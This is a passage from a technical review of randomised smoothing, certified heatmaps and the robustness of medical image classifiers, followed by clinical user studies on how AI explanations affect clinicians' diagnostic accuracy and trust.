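where $G$ is the averaged score and $\epsilon$ the noise. The derivative of an average is the average of the derivatives, so the software can compute a gradient map for each noisy copy and average the maps.

*SmoothGrad* (2017) introduced this average to reduce noise in the maps of standard models, whose gradients fluctuate sharply between nearly identical images. For a standard model, SmoothGrad describes a smoothed version that nobody deploys, but for a smoothed model it is the gradient of the deployed score, apart from sampling error. *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution* proves this.

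For the network that outputs the larger of two pixels, swapping values of 0.51 and 0.50 moves all the importance in the plain gradient map from one pixel to the other. With noise of σ = 0.25, either pixel can be the brighter one in a given noisy copy. The smoothed gradient therefore splits the importance 51% to 49%, and the swap only reverses those shares.

Many programs discard the sign of each gradient before averaging. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that the resulting map is not the gradient of any smoothed model. Suppose the gradient at a pixel in healthy lung is +1 on half of the noisy copies and −1 on the other half. The signed average is correctly 0, because the averaged score does not respond to that pixel. The average of the absolute values is 1, so the map would show healthy lung as highly important.

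#### Averaged scores and majority votes

Another mismatch is that the certificate applies to a majority vote, while SmoothGrad explains an average score, and the two can give different diagnoses. Suppose the network gives a disease probability of 0.55 on 60% of the copies and 0.05 on the rest. The majority vote is "disease", but a SmoothGrad map would explain the average probability of 0.35, which means "healthy".

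Averaging the gradients of the individual votes doesn't solve this. Suppose a model labels a scan "disease" if one pixel is brighter than 0.5, and that pixel is 0.82. With σ = 0.25, the model labels about 90% of the noisy copies "disease", and brightening the pixel by 0.01 raises that share by about 0.7 percentage points. But each vote jumps from 0 to 1 at the threshold and has zero gradient on either side, so the average gradient is zero.

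A formula in the proof from *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution* offers a way round this:

$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb{E}[h(x+\epsilon)] = \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\,\mathbb{E}[\epsilon\,h(x+\epsilon)]$$

Let $h$ be 1 when the network outputs "disease" and 0 otherwise. The software then only has to average the noise patterns added to the copies classified as "disease". A pixel scores highly if the noise tended to brighten it in those copies. The resulting heatmap explains the vote itself, but it usually takes many more copies for the random patterns to cancel out.

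Researchers often use the averaged score as a stand-in for the vote. *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (2019) did so to attack smoothed models and found that the resulting perturbations also worked against the vote, which suggests that the two usually behave alike. A hospital could still compare the two on each scan and withhold the heatmap when they disagree.

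Grad-CAM is harder to apply to a smoothed model, which is not itself a neural network and has no last convolutional layer. Averaging Grad-CAM maps over the noisy copies may give a useful summary, but no mathematical identity equates the average with a Grad-CAM map of the smoothed model. Occlusion uses only the model's output, so it can test the smoothed model directly, but it requires a new set of noisy copies for every position of the occluding square.

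### Aligned gradients in smoothed networks

Adversarially trained networks tend to have perceptually aligned gradients, meaning that following the gradient changes an image in ways people recognise. In *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019) tested whether smoothing also produces such gradients. They smoothed a 50-layer network for everyday photographs with σ = 0.5, then altered photographs step by step to raise the score of a chosen class, averaging the gradient over 20 noisy copies at each step.

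With a standard network, the photographs just became grainy. With the smoothed network, as with an adversarially trained one, they came to resemble the chosen class. The pictures often lacked overall coherence, and one showed several overlapping solar dishes. Small values of σ scattered features of the class around the image, while large values tended to produce a single object.

Kaur and colleagues' results were early evidence that readable gradients come with robustness in general, not only with adversarial training. The evidence is indirect for medicine. They judged the pictures by eye, and they changed the images by an ℓ2 distance of up to 40, far beyond any radius that smoothing can certify. They also averaged the network's raw scores before converting them into probabilities, because this gave better-looking pictures, so the pictures do not show exactly what drives the smoothed classifier's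 vote.

The effect of σ could matter for diagnosis, because a preference for one large object might suit a lung mass but not early retinopathy, where the signs are a few scattered dots. Tests on photographs of subjects such as dogs and solar dishes cannot settle this.

### Certifying a heatmap pixel by pixel

Even the correct gradient map is not guaranteed to remain stable under attack. Earlier certificates for heatmaps gave one number per image, such as the smallest possible overlap between the most important pixels before and after an attack. A doctor cannot tell from that number which parts of the map are secure. *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (Anani, Lorenz et al., 2025) certifies each pixel separately.

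They treat the heatmap as a segmentation, a picture in which every pixel belongs to a class. Here the classes are "important" and "unimportant".

1. Choose a percentage $K$, such as 10%.
2. Make 100 noisy copies of the image, with σ = 0.15, and compute a heatmap for each.
3. In every heatmap, label the top $K$% of pixels "important" and the rest "unimportant".
4. For each pixel, count how often it received each label.
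5. Certify a label if its true probability exceeds a threshold τ of 0.75, with 99.9% confidence. Otherwise, abstain and colour the pixel grey.

The certified radius is $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(\tau)$, or about 0.10. If a pixel on the edge of a tumour is among the top 10% in 97 of the 100 maps, the method certifies it as important. If a pixel in healthy lung is in the top 10% in 2 maps, the method certifies it as unimportant. It abstains on a pixel in a hazy border that is in the top 10% in 60 maps.

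A label needs clearly more than 75 of the 100 maps, because the test allows for sampling error. Stricter certificates need more copies. When Anani and colleagues raised τ to 0.95, they could not certify any pixels, because a pixel whose true rate was exactly 95% would still agree in all 100 maps about 0.6% of the time, more than the permitted error of 0.1%.

They tested 12 heatmap methods on five networks for everyday photographs. To measure localisation, they put four photographs of different classes into a 2 by 2 grid and calculated what share of the certified important pixels fell in the correct photograph. A random map would score 25%.

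| Heatmap | Share of pixels certified | Certified localisation |
|---|---|---|
| RISE, on the input image | Highest | Nearly perfect at K = 10% |
| LRP, on the input image | Second highest | Nearly perfect at K = 10% |
| Plain gradient, on the input image | Close to zero | High, but from very few pixels |
| Grad-CAM, at the last layer | Moderate to high | Nearly perfect at K = 10% |
| Plain gradient, at the last layer | Nearly all | No better than random |

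RISE randomly masks the image thousands of times and gives each pixel a high score if the output tends to stay high when that pixel is visible. LRP, or layer-wise relevance propagation, divides the output among the neurons of each earlier layer in turn, keeping the total constant, until it reaches the pixels. RISE and LRP had the best balance of certified pixels, localisation and faithfulness. Integrated gradients had almost no certified pixels on the input image. The rows show results for an 18-layer convolutional network. RISE also did well on a vision transformer, where the Grad-CAM family did poorly.

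RISE used 6,000 masked images for each map, so one certified heatmap made from 100 noisy copies needs 600,000 runs of the network. LRP needs roughly one forward and one backward pass per copy, which makes it far more practical for a clinic. Because of the computation required, Anani and colleagues tested only 100 images, and they chose images that two of the networks classified with high confidence. Difficult scans might leave many more grey pixels.

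### What a certified heatmap promises

A pixel certified as important is guaranteed to stay in the important class under any perturbation with an ℓ2 length below 0.10. On a 224 by 224 colour image, a perturbation of that length, spread evenly, changes each colour value by about a fifteenth of a grey level. The guarantee applies only to the map built from the noisy copies, so it does not cover what the doctor sees if a vendor computes a certified map but displays an ordinary one.

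A certified map can still be useless. At the last layer, the plain gradient produced almost the same grid pattern for every image, and the pattern was almost fully certified because it hardly depended on the image. Removing the highlighted pixels sharply lowered the network's confidence, which would normally count as evidence of faithfulness, but Anani and colleagues suspect that the grid-shaped holes disrupted the network wherever they fell. A buyer who relied only on the certification rate and the deletion curve would have chosen one of the worst maps in the study.

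The certificate also does not cover the diagnosis. If the hospital uses an unsmoothed model, a perturbation inside the radius could change the diagnosis without changing any certified pixel in the heatmap. Certifying the diagnosis as well would guard against this, but only for perturbations within the smaller of the two radii.

Certification does not make a shortcut any safer. If a model relies on the chest drain, the drain is likely to stay among the top pixels in nearly every noisy copy, while the faint edge of the collapsed lung may appear there in only some copies and end up grey. A radiologist who knows about the shortcut would recognise the certified map as a warning, but one who doesn't might mistake the grey edge for a technical limitation and the certified drain for a solid finding.

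### Small and faint lesions

The noise that hides adversarial perturbations can also hide small signs of disease. Suppose a lesion is 20 grey levels brighter than its surroundings, and an ideal detector knows exactly where to look. With σ = 0.25, the noise has a standard deviation of 64 grey levels. If diseased and healthy scans are equally common, the detector's best possible accuracy across both is as follows.

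| Lesion size in pixels | ℓ2 length of the lesion | Correct answers on noisy copies | Largest radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 by 3 | 0.24 | 68% | 0.12 |
| 10 by 10 | 0.78 | 94% | 0.39 |
| 100 by 100 | 7.8 | Nearly 100% | 3.9 |

The detector still classifies the 3 by 3 lesion correctly by majority vote, but it cannot certify that answer beyond a radius of 0.12. No model could certify both the healthy scan and the scan with the lesion beyond this radius, because adding the lesion changes the scan by an ℓ2 length of only 0.24. A model that certifies the healthy scan at a radius of 0.32 must therefore still classify it as healthy after the lesion is added. More generally, a model will miss any lesion whose ℓ2 length is smaller than the radius it certifies for the healthy scan. For the largest lesion, 100,000 copies could certify a radius of only about 1.0, compared with the theoretical 3.9.

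Real networks do worse than the ideal detector. Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues (2020) showed in *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* that smoothing can shrink the region of images that a model assigns to a class. For example, a model might report a disease only if one measurement lies within 0.15 of the value typical of that disease. For a patient with exactly that value, about 79% of the noisy copies stay within this range when σ = 0.12. Only 45% do when σ = 0.25, so the majority vote is "healthy" even for this patient.

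On small everyday photographs, raising σ from 0.12 to 1 lowered accuracy from 93.4% to 72.8% on the best class and from 67.8% to 20.8% on the worst. The average radius among correctly classified images rose from 0.34 to 1.07. A vendor could therefore report a larger radius as progress even if the diagnostic model missed most cases of one disease.

Results for outlining anatomy in chest X-rays follow the same pattern. In *Certification of Deep Learning Models for Medical Image Segmentation*, Laousy, Araujo and colleagues (2023) applied smoothing to models that outline organs and lesions, using a diffusion model to clean each noisy copy before the models outlined it. The table gives the certified Dice score for their most robust network. Dice measures overlap and is 1 for a perfect outline.

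| Structure | No noise | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lungs | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Heart | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| Collarbones | 0.93 | 0.78 | 0.63 | 0.28 |

The collarbones were the smallest structures in the test, yet they are much larger and brighter than an early lung nodule. The scores also leave out pixels where the method abstained, which became more common around the collarbones as the noise grew. Fine borders of skin lesions became less sharp, probably because the cleaning step removed detail. Mammograms may be especially vulnerable to such a step. *Understanding the robustness of deep neural network classifiers for breast cancer screening* (Oleszkiewicz, Makino and colleagues, 2020) found that filtering out fine detail made microcalcifications, tiny calcium deposits that can be a sign of cancer, harder to see.

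Results for diagnosis vary widely between types of image. In *PromptSmooth*, Hussein, Shamshad and colleagues adapted medical models that match images with text descriptions. They adjusted only the text prompts, not the networks, to make the models more robust to noise. Certified accuracy is the share of images that a model classifies correctly with at least the stated radius.

| Images | Guessing | Radius 0.1 | Radius 0.25 | Radius 0.5 |
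|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colon tissue, nine classes | 11% | 81.8% | 81.0% | 74.8% |
| COVID-19 X-rays, two classes | 50% | 69.0% | 68.4% | 52.8% |
| Pneumonia X-rays, three classes | 33% | 40.8% | 35.8% | 33.4% |

The guessing rates assume classes of equal size, and by that measure both X-ray models were close to guessing at a radius of 0.5. Their accuracy without any attack was hardly better, at 53.0% and 34.6%, so nearly all their correct answers were certified. A model that gives most scans the same answer would produce this pattern, since a constant answer is perfectly robust. The tissue and X-ray tests used different networks, so the type of image may not be the only reason for the gap.

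Newer defences may narrow this gap. *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (Dhar, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence that adds randomness inside the network as well as to the image, and reports certified accuracy up to 7.3% higher than earlier defences on chest X-rays. Overall accuracy can rise without any improvement for small findings, because large and obvious ones may account for most of the gain.

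The usual remedy is to train the network on noisy images, but this may not be enough for faint lesions. In *No Surprises* (2020), a study of lung nodules on CT, strong noise lowered a baseline network's score on real nodules from 0.86 to 0.78. Networks trained with that type of noise were not much more resistant to it, while the scores of adversarially trained networks fell less.

Training a model to keep using the lesions seems more promising. *Look at What Matters* (2026) tested models that grade diabetic retinopathy on three sets of retinal photographs from sources not used in training. Sensor noise lowered a standard model's agreement with the reference grades by 0.065, from 0.648, on a scale where 1 is perfect. For a model trained to find the same lesion evidence in clean and degraded photographs, agreement fell by 0.036, from 0.704. The experiment did not use randomised smoothing, but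 a smoothed model also depends on recognising lesions through noise.

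## What explanations do to clinicians' diagnoses and trust

To test whether explanations improve decisions, researchers give clinicians a model's diagnosis with or without an explanation and compare their answers. The results are easiest to interpret when researchers separate the cases the model got right from those it got wrong.

For a yes-or-no question, let $a$ be the share of cases the model gets right, $r$ the share of its right answers that a clinician follows, and $w$ the share of its wrong answers that the clinician follows. Then

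$$\text{clinician's accuracy} = a\,r + (1-a)(1-w)$$

An explanation that helps clinicians check the model raises $r$, lowers $w$, or does both, while one that merely persuades them raises both $r$ and $w$. Suppose the model is right 80% of the time, and a persuasive explanation raises $r$ by 5 points and $w$ by 15. Accuracy improves by 0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 15 = 1 point. A trial that reported only average accuracy would show a benefit, even though clinicians had become much worse at catching the model's errors.

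### Radiologists and step-by-step reasoning

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026, *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*) gave 101 US radiologists 20 real cases each, with a short description and CT or MRI images. The radiologists typed each diagnosis in their own words. One group had no help. The other radiologists saw the output of GPT-4, a language model that can also read images, in one of three formats. The table shows how often the radiologists' diagnoses matched the model's.

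| Format | Model right | Accuracy gain over no AI | Match, model right | Match, model wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis, little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 points | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| Ranked list of five diagnoses | 65% (first item) | 2.5 points | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 91–94% | 30% |

Only the 12.2-point gain was statistically significant. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that visible reasoning helps radiologists judge whether to follow the model. The comparison with the list supports this, since radiologists matched the model's wrong answers far more often when those answers came at the top of a list. A list of five may look complete and discourage radiologists from looking for other diagnoses.

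Radiologists who saw the reasoning, however, matched wrong answers about as often as those who saw a single diagnosis with hardly any explanation. LMU München's press release *Medizinische Diagnosen* warns that both brief answers and lists can encourage misplaced trust. The figures support this warning for lists but not for brief answers.

GPT-4 also diagnosed better when it reasoned step by step, getting 16 of the 20 cases right instead of 15. That one extra case could account for up to 5 of the 7.2 points that separated the two groups. The researchers therefore repeated the comparison on cases where the model's diagnoses and explanations were equally right or wrong in every format. Accuracy on just these eight cases was 94.0% with the reasoning, 95.8% with the list, 89.6% with the single diagnosis and 77.6% without AI, and the reasoning had no significant advantage.

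Spitzer and colleagues reply that this comparison leaves out the cases where the format made the most difference. When they kept all the cases and adjusted for whether the diagnosis and explanation were correct, the reasoning still outperformed the single diagnosis (P = 0.016). The advantage may well be real but is probably smaller than the headline figure.

It is also unclear how closely the radiologists checked the reasoning. If they had used it to test the diagnosis, they should have followed correct diagnoses less often when the reasoning was wrong. Instead, they matched the correct diagnosis in 94.0% of cases with wrong reasoning and 90.8% of cases with correct reasoning. The cases differed in difficulty, so this doesn't rule out checking, but it suggests that the radiologists paid more attention to the diagnosis than to the reasoning.

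### Skin disease, doctors and lay people

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger experiment that included heatmaps. *Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026, according to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*. In the first part, 623 people without medical training each classified 12 photographs as melanoma or a harmless mole. The model was wrong on two of each person's 12 photographs.

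Each participant saw the model's prediction and confidence, either alone or with one of three explanations: a Grad-CAM heatmap, similar images with the same label, or a written explanation from a language model. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, from the participants' unaided answers.

| Format | Model right | Model wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction alone | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
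| Grad-CAM heatmap | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Formats that helped more when the model was right also hurt more when it was wrong, as one would expect if they worked by persuasion. Every format still raised overall accuracy, because the model was right five times as often as it was wrong. If people reacted the same way to a weaker model, the written explanation would do worse than the prediction alone once the model's accuracy fell below about 58%.

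The heatmap changed little. Compared with the prediction alone, it added 0.9 points when the model was right and subtracted another 0.7 when it was wrong. This may be partly because the mole is usually obvious in a close-up photograph, so highlighting it gives the viewer little to check.

The language model wrote its explanations to fit a classifier's prediction, so they sometimes supported a wrong diagnosis. In one case, the classifier mistook an unusual but harmless mole for melanoma, and the explanation supported that diagnosis by noting that the mole's two halves did not match. The observation was plausible, but it did not describe how the classifier had reached its answer.

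In the second part, 153 primary-care doctors named up to three possible diagnoses for each of 12 skin images, a much harder task than sorting melanomas from moles. Without AI, the doctors' first choice was right only 11.5% of the time, and AI support raised this by 21.5 percentage points. The model's wrong predictions barely changed the doctors' accuracy, whichever format they saw. Xu and colleagues conclude that the doctors resisted the model's errors.

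The doctors' low initial accuracy makes that conclusion less secure. Each doctor saw about 2.5 wrong predictions, or roughly 380 across all doctors. At 11.5% accuracy, they would have started with only about 44 correct diagnoses in those cases that the model could have led them to change. A doctor who switched from one wrong diagnosis to a different wrong one suggested by the model would have followed bad advice without changing the accuracy score.

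Xu and colleagues also compared the doctors with 320 medical students who did the same task. More of the students than of the doctors were right only on images that the model also got right. This supports the idea that experience protects against deferring to the model, but the measure would also count someone as deferential if they simply couldn't diagnose the images that the model got wrong.

Zewe, in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, reports that clinicians performed best with a prediction and no explanation. Doctors' accuracy did rise most in that group, but the gap between it and the group given written explanations was 8.1 points, with a confidence interval from 20.7 points in favour of the prediction alone to 4.4 points in favour of the explanation. The study is therefore compatible with written explanations making doctors much less accurate, making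 no difference or making them slightly more accurate.

The experiment also varied whether participants gave their own answer before or after seeing the model's. Among doctors who received written explanations, seeing the model's answer first increased the share of deferential participants by 19 percentage points. Final accuracy was about the same in either order. Xu and colleagues recommend that clinicians commit to a diagnosis before seeing the model's. Spitzer and colleagues lean toward showing the model's answer first, citing research in which early suggestions improved diagnosis and late ones hardly helped.

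### Brain scans and advice that clinicians ignored

*Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans* (Yesil, 2026) describes a trial in *The Lancet Digital Health* in which ignoring good AI advice did more damage than following bad AI advice. This is evidently the same trial reported in a preprint abstract, *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging* (Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues, 2024), because the design and number of participants match.

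Fifty radiologists and 75 less experienced clinicians looked for bleeding in 50 head CT scans. They read every scan in three separate sessions, once without AI, once with an AI prediction, and once with a prediction and annotations on the scan. The order was random. The AI's advice was right in 80% of cases.

Right advice was four times as common as wrong advice, which helps to explain the main result. Over 50 scans, a clinician who overruled 15% of the right advice would make six errors, while one who accepted 40% of the wrong advice would make four. Clinicians could therefore accept wrong advice at a much higher rate than they overruled right advice, and still make more errors by overruling. With a more accurate model, overruling right advice would account for an even larger share of the errors.

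Gaube and colleagues found that annotations made clinicians less likely to ignore good advice, particularly on difficult scans that did show a bleed. With accurate annotated advice, the odds of a correct answer were 1.84 times the odds without AI. At that ratio, a clinician who was right 80% of the time unaided would be right about 88% of the time. But the comparison combines the effect of the annotation with that of the prediction itself. It also covers only accurate advice, so it cannot show whether annotations made wrong advice more convincing too.

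Annotations did not save a significant amount of time. Yesil reports a difference of 1.8 seconds per scan compared with unaided reading, and suggests that clinicians used the time they might have saved to verify the highlighted areas. If so, that is a good sign, because annotations can work as a check only if someone examines them.

### Heatmaps that exposed a biased model

The best-known earlier trial, *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023), tested whether explanations can keep clinicians from being misled by a model with a systematic fault. Clinicians in 13 US states diagnosed acutely ill hospital patients from written case descriptions. Jabbour and colleagues randomly assigned them to see the model's predictions with or without image-based explanations.

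Jabbour and colleagues reported that a standard model with explanations raised clinicians' accuracy by 4.4 points over their baseline. A systematically biased model lowered it by 11.3 points, and explanations did not reverse the loss. At those rates, one biased model would cancel the gains from between two and three standard models, each used on the same number of patients.

The explanations highlighted irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. The heatmaps made the shortcut visible to clinicians, but the clinicians' accuracy did not recover.

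This matters because people hope that a faithful heatmap will reveal when a model relies on a chest drain or a metal letter. For that to help, a clinician has to notice the odd highlight, realize that it means the model may be wrong, and change the diagnosis. The trial's results don't show which of these steps failed. For example, a clinician may have seen a highlight on a bone and assumed that the model had found something meaningful there.

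*Fool Me Once?* (2024) compared saliency maps with written explanations in a user study of clinicians reading chest X-rays. Written explanations alone led to severe over-reliance, but they could help when combined with saliency maps. Whether an explanation's quality matched that of the advice strongly predicted how useful it was. A good explanation helps clinicians accept a right answer and a poor one helps them reject a wrong answer, but an explanation that looks good misleads them when the answer is wrong.

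Heatmaps have also added little when the model was sound. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain MRIs. Their accuracy was 82.5% unaided and 87.7% with the model's prediction. Adding a SmoothGrad heatmap raised it to 88.5%, but the 0.8-point gain was not significant. The neurosurgeons went through the three conditions in sequence, so practice could explain some of that gain.

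The review rated only eight of its studies (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias, including the neurosurgeons' study. In another of the eight, 97 clinicians gave Grad-CAM high ratings for trust and understandability, but the study did not measure their decisions.

Two other studies gave clinicians only correct advice. In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (2023), each physician read eight chest X-rays, with or without annotations that showed where to find the suspected condition. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* also used only correct advice and lists this as a limitation. When all the advice is correct, a clinician who accepts it without checking gets a perfect score, so these studies cannot show whether the explanations helped clinicians check the advice or only persuaded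 them to accept it.

### What clinicians report about their trust

Clinicians' stated trust is easier to raise than their diagnostic accuracy. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2023), 116 clinicians diagnosed skin images in three phases, first without AI, then with a model's diagnosis, and finally with both the diagnosis and an explanation. The explanation named the recognised signs of melanoma that the model had found and outlined where they were in the image.

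According to the published abstract, explanations significantly increased dermatologists' confidence in their diagnoses and their trust in the system. The study's phases always came in the same order, so growing familiarity with the system could have contributed to both increases.

The researchers also tested whether clinicians trusted the model more when its reasons resembled their own. Among 871 images on which the clinician and the model agreed, the correlation was 0.087, according to the journal version. Resemblance therefore accounted for less than 1% of the variation in trust. As expected, the correlation disappeared in the phase without explanations.

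*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2024), a follow-up eye-tracking study, found that 76 dermatologists were significantly more accurate with explanations than with the model's diagnosis alone (P = 0.013). In the part of the study that used an eye-tracking device, average balanced accuracy rose from 84.0% to 86.3%. This is among the better results for explanations, but it does not separate cases the model got right from those it got wrong.

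In other studies, clinicians' trust did not track their accuracy. Radiologists in Spitzer and colleagues' study found the AI about equally helpful in every format, even though their accuracy differed between formats. In Xu and colleagues' study, heatmaps and written explanations each significantly raised primary-care doctors' confidence, by about three points. The prediction alone did not, so a hospital that chose among these tools by doctors' confidence would have passed over the one associated with the largest gain in accuracy.

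Doctors' confidence is useful when it tracks their accuracy. The correlation between the two was 0.08 when the doctors worked without AI and 0.49 when they had written explanations. When the model was wrong, the other formats, including heatmaps, made confidence match accuracy less well. Written explanations therefore gave these doctors a better sense of when they were right, although they did not lead to the highest accuracy.

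Studies of whether explanations increase clinicians' trust have had mixed results. *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust in AI* reviewed seven studies of medical imaging. Four found that explanations were associated with greater trust, two found little or no effect, and one was inconclusive. In one of the positive studies, 70% of pathologists agreed that explanations had increased their trust, and about 10% disagreed.

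Individual clinicians differ too. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) asked ten sonographers to estimate fetal age from ultrasound images. The model's predictions reduced their average error from 23.5 to 15.7 days. The researchers also measured appropriate reliance directly, and found that trust, reliance and performance varied among sonographers. With ten participants, the average can easily improve even if the model makes one of them less accurate.

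Some clinicians may not base their trust on explanations. Mingels and Penders (2026), in *Investigating Context in How Clinicians Make Sense of AI*, reanalysed interviews with eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands. The clinicians were more interested in how to act on the model's output than in how the model worked. They left trust and accountability largely to institutions, yet reported little legal or organisational support for dealing with uncertainty or errors. Eight clinicians in one country cannot represent the profession, but if the pattern is common, many doctors will assume the hospital has already vetted a heatmap and will not examine it for signs of a fault.

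### Check or persuasion?

Some researchers think explanations can help clinicians catch a model's errors. Others think explanations mainly make the model's answers more convincing, whether or not they are right.

The first group can cite *Explainable AI for medical imaging* (Folke, Yang and colleagues, 2021), which explained a pneumothorax model to medical experts by showing them selected example images. The experts could then predict the model's diagnoses, and they were more willing to certify the model on cases it got right than on cases it got wrong. Experts who can see a collapsed lung unaided would show some of this pattern anyway, so the explanations may not account for all of it. Still, the pattern is desirable, as is the radiologists' greater resistance to wrong answers when shown step-by-step reasoning rather than a list.

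The first evidence that explanations persuade people comes from Xu and colleagues' lay participants, whose results fit the expected pattern in all four formats. Clinicians can be persuaded too. *Evaluating the Explainability of Attributes and Prototypes for a Medical Classification Model* (2024) found that six radiology experts trusted a wrong prediction more when the model explained it, though the sample is very small and the result concerns stated trust. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) report both improved accuracy and false reliance in the same physicians, as we would expect if a fairly accurate model persuaded them.

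An earlier chest X-ray study, *User Trust on an Explainable AI-based Medical Diagnosis Support System* (2022), concluded that radiologists relied too much on explanations of wrong predictions. The radiologists' own explanations did not differ significantly from the model's for any finding except lung opacity. This is limited evidence of overreliance, because a small study can easily miss a real difference.

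Expertise accounts for part of the disagreement. A doctor can check an explanation against the scan, which a lay person may be unable to do. Lay participants who deferred to the model were less accurate on their own than the others (65.8% versus 72.5%), so those who most needed help were also the easiest to mislead. Experience may matter less among trained specialists. In the eye-tracking study, dermatologists' experience did not correlate with how much they gained from explanations.

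The type of explanation also matters. Text can supply a complete argument, which a reader may accept without looking at the image again. A heatmap shows only a location, so the clinician must still decide what is there. This may be why written explanations had the largest effects in both directions on lay people, and why *Fool Me Once?* found that text worked better with a saliency map beside it. *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT*, a study of cancer staging, similarly found that one type of local explanation helped radiologists verify individual lesions but not the logic that turned them into a stage. Radiologists most trusted the type that followed their usual clinical reasoning.

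How well explanations work may depend most on the task. *A review on artificial intelligence for the diagnosis of fractures* describes an experiment by Vasconcelos and colleagues in which explanations reduced over-reliance when they were simpler than the task, or when participants earned money for right answers. The benefit disappeared when the task was difficult and the explanations were equally complicated.

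This principle fits several of the medical results. A small bleed in a head CT can be hard to find but fairly easy to confirm once somebody marks it, so an annotation saves the clinician work. In a close-up of a mole, everyone can already see where to look. The hard part is deciding what the mole is, and a heatmap doesn't help with that. A heatmap also doesn't help much when the model relies on an unexpected feature, such as bone density, because judging whether that feature is relevant takes more thought than judging the original scan.

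There is little evidence that heatmaps help clinicians check a model's diagnoses. They changed accuracy very little among lay people and neurosurgeons, and image-based explanations did not protect clinicians from a biased model. Annotations on brain scans have the best case, because they made clinicians less likely to ignore right answers. The case for step-by-step text is stronger in some respects, but a text explanation can be persuasive without describing what the model did.

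### Hardened and standard models

None of these trials compared the explanations of a hardened model with those of a standard one. Xu and colleagues trained their melanoma model with conditional domain adversarial training, but they used it to make accuracy similar across skin tones, and it does not defend against adversarial perturbations. The neurosurgeons' study used SmoothGrad maps, which are related to randomised smoothing because both methods average over noisy copies of the input, but it compared levels of support rather than kinds of model.

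The closest evidence on hardening comes from ratings. Radiologists rated hardened models' maps as matching the pathology better, and graduate students reported about one point more trust on a five-point scale. Neither group used the maps to make diagnoses, so the ratings are compatible with either side of the dispute.

A convincing heatmap is evidence that a model is right only if its heatmaps look convincing more often when it is right than when it is wrong. Suppose a model is right on 90 of 100 scans, and its heatmap looks convincing on 81 of the 90 right answers and 9 of the 10 wrong ones. A doctor who sees a convincing heatmap can be 90% sure that the model is right, the same as without the heatmap. If the heatmap instead looks convincing on the same 81 right answers but only 2 of the wrong ones, the model is right about 98% of the time when the heatmap is convincing and about 53% of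 the time (9 of 17) when it is not.

The first kind of map can only persuade, while the second gives the doctor a good reason to look again. The two would still earn similar average ratings, because the first looks convincing on 90 of the 100 scans and the second on 83. Hardening could produce either kind. Lunk and colleagues' hardened networks gave cleaner maps even for wrong answers, which is slight evidence that it produces the first. Hardening can also lower a model's accuracy, which would make the first kind more harmful because it would support more wrong answers.

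## Testing a hardened model's explanations before clinical use

A heatmap is worth relying on only if it looks different when the model is wrong, and maps that look better overall can be worse at this. Suppose a model is right on 90 of 100 scans, and its heatmaps look convincing on 30% of its right answers and 10% of its wrong ones. Then 27 convincing maps accompany right answers and 1 accompanies a wrong answer, so a convincing map raises the chance that the model is right from 90% to 96%. If a second model is just as accurate but its maps look convincing on 80% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones, a convincing map raises the chance only to 92%.

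The calculation is simplest in odds. If $a$ is the model's accuracy, and $c_R$ and $c_W$ are the shares of right and wrong answers that come with convincing maps, then

$$\text{odds that the model is right, given a convincing map} = \frac{a}{1-a}\times\frac{c_R}{c_W}$$

Starting odds of 9 to 1 become 27 to 1 with the first model's ratio of 3, and 12 to 1 with the second model's ratio of 1.33.

| Per 100 scans | First model | Second model |
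|---|---|---|
| Convincing maps | 28 | 78 |
| Chance the model is right, convincing map | 96% | 92% |
| Chance the model is right, unconvincing map | 88% | 82% |
| Errors among the scans with unconvincing maps | 9 of 72 | 4 of 22 |

The second model's maps would score much higher in a rating study, although each convincing map is weaker evidence that the answer is right. Its unconvincing maps are stronger evidence of an error, but only four of the ten errors have one. With either model, most answers with an unconvincing map are still right, so the doctor should look again rather than automatically overrule the model.

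Estimating $c_W$ takes many wrong answers. A test set of 100 scans contains only ten wrong answers, and if one of them has a convincing map, the 95% confidence interval for $c_W$ runs from 0.3% to 45%. That interval is so wide that the maps could look convincing more often on wrong answers than on right ones. With 10 convincing maps among 100 wrong answers, the interval narrows to between 5% and 18%, which puts the 96% between 94% and 98%. The people who rate the maps must not know the correct diagnosis, or they will mark a map down because the answer beside it is wrong.

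A study with clinicians is expensive, so it makes sense to run the cheaper technical tests first.

### Matched models and a stated threat

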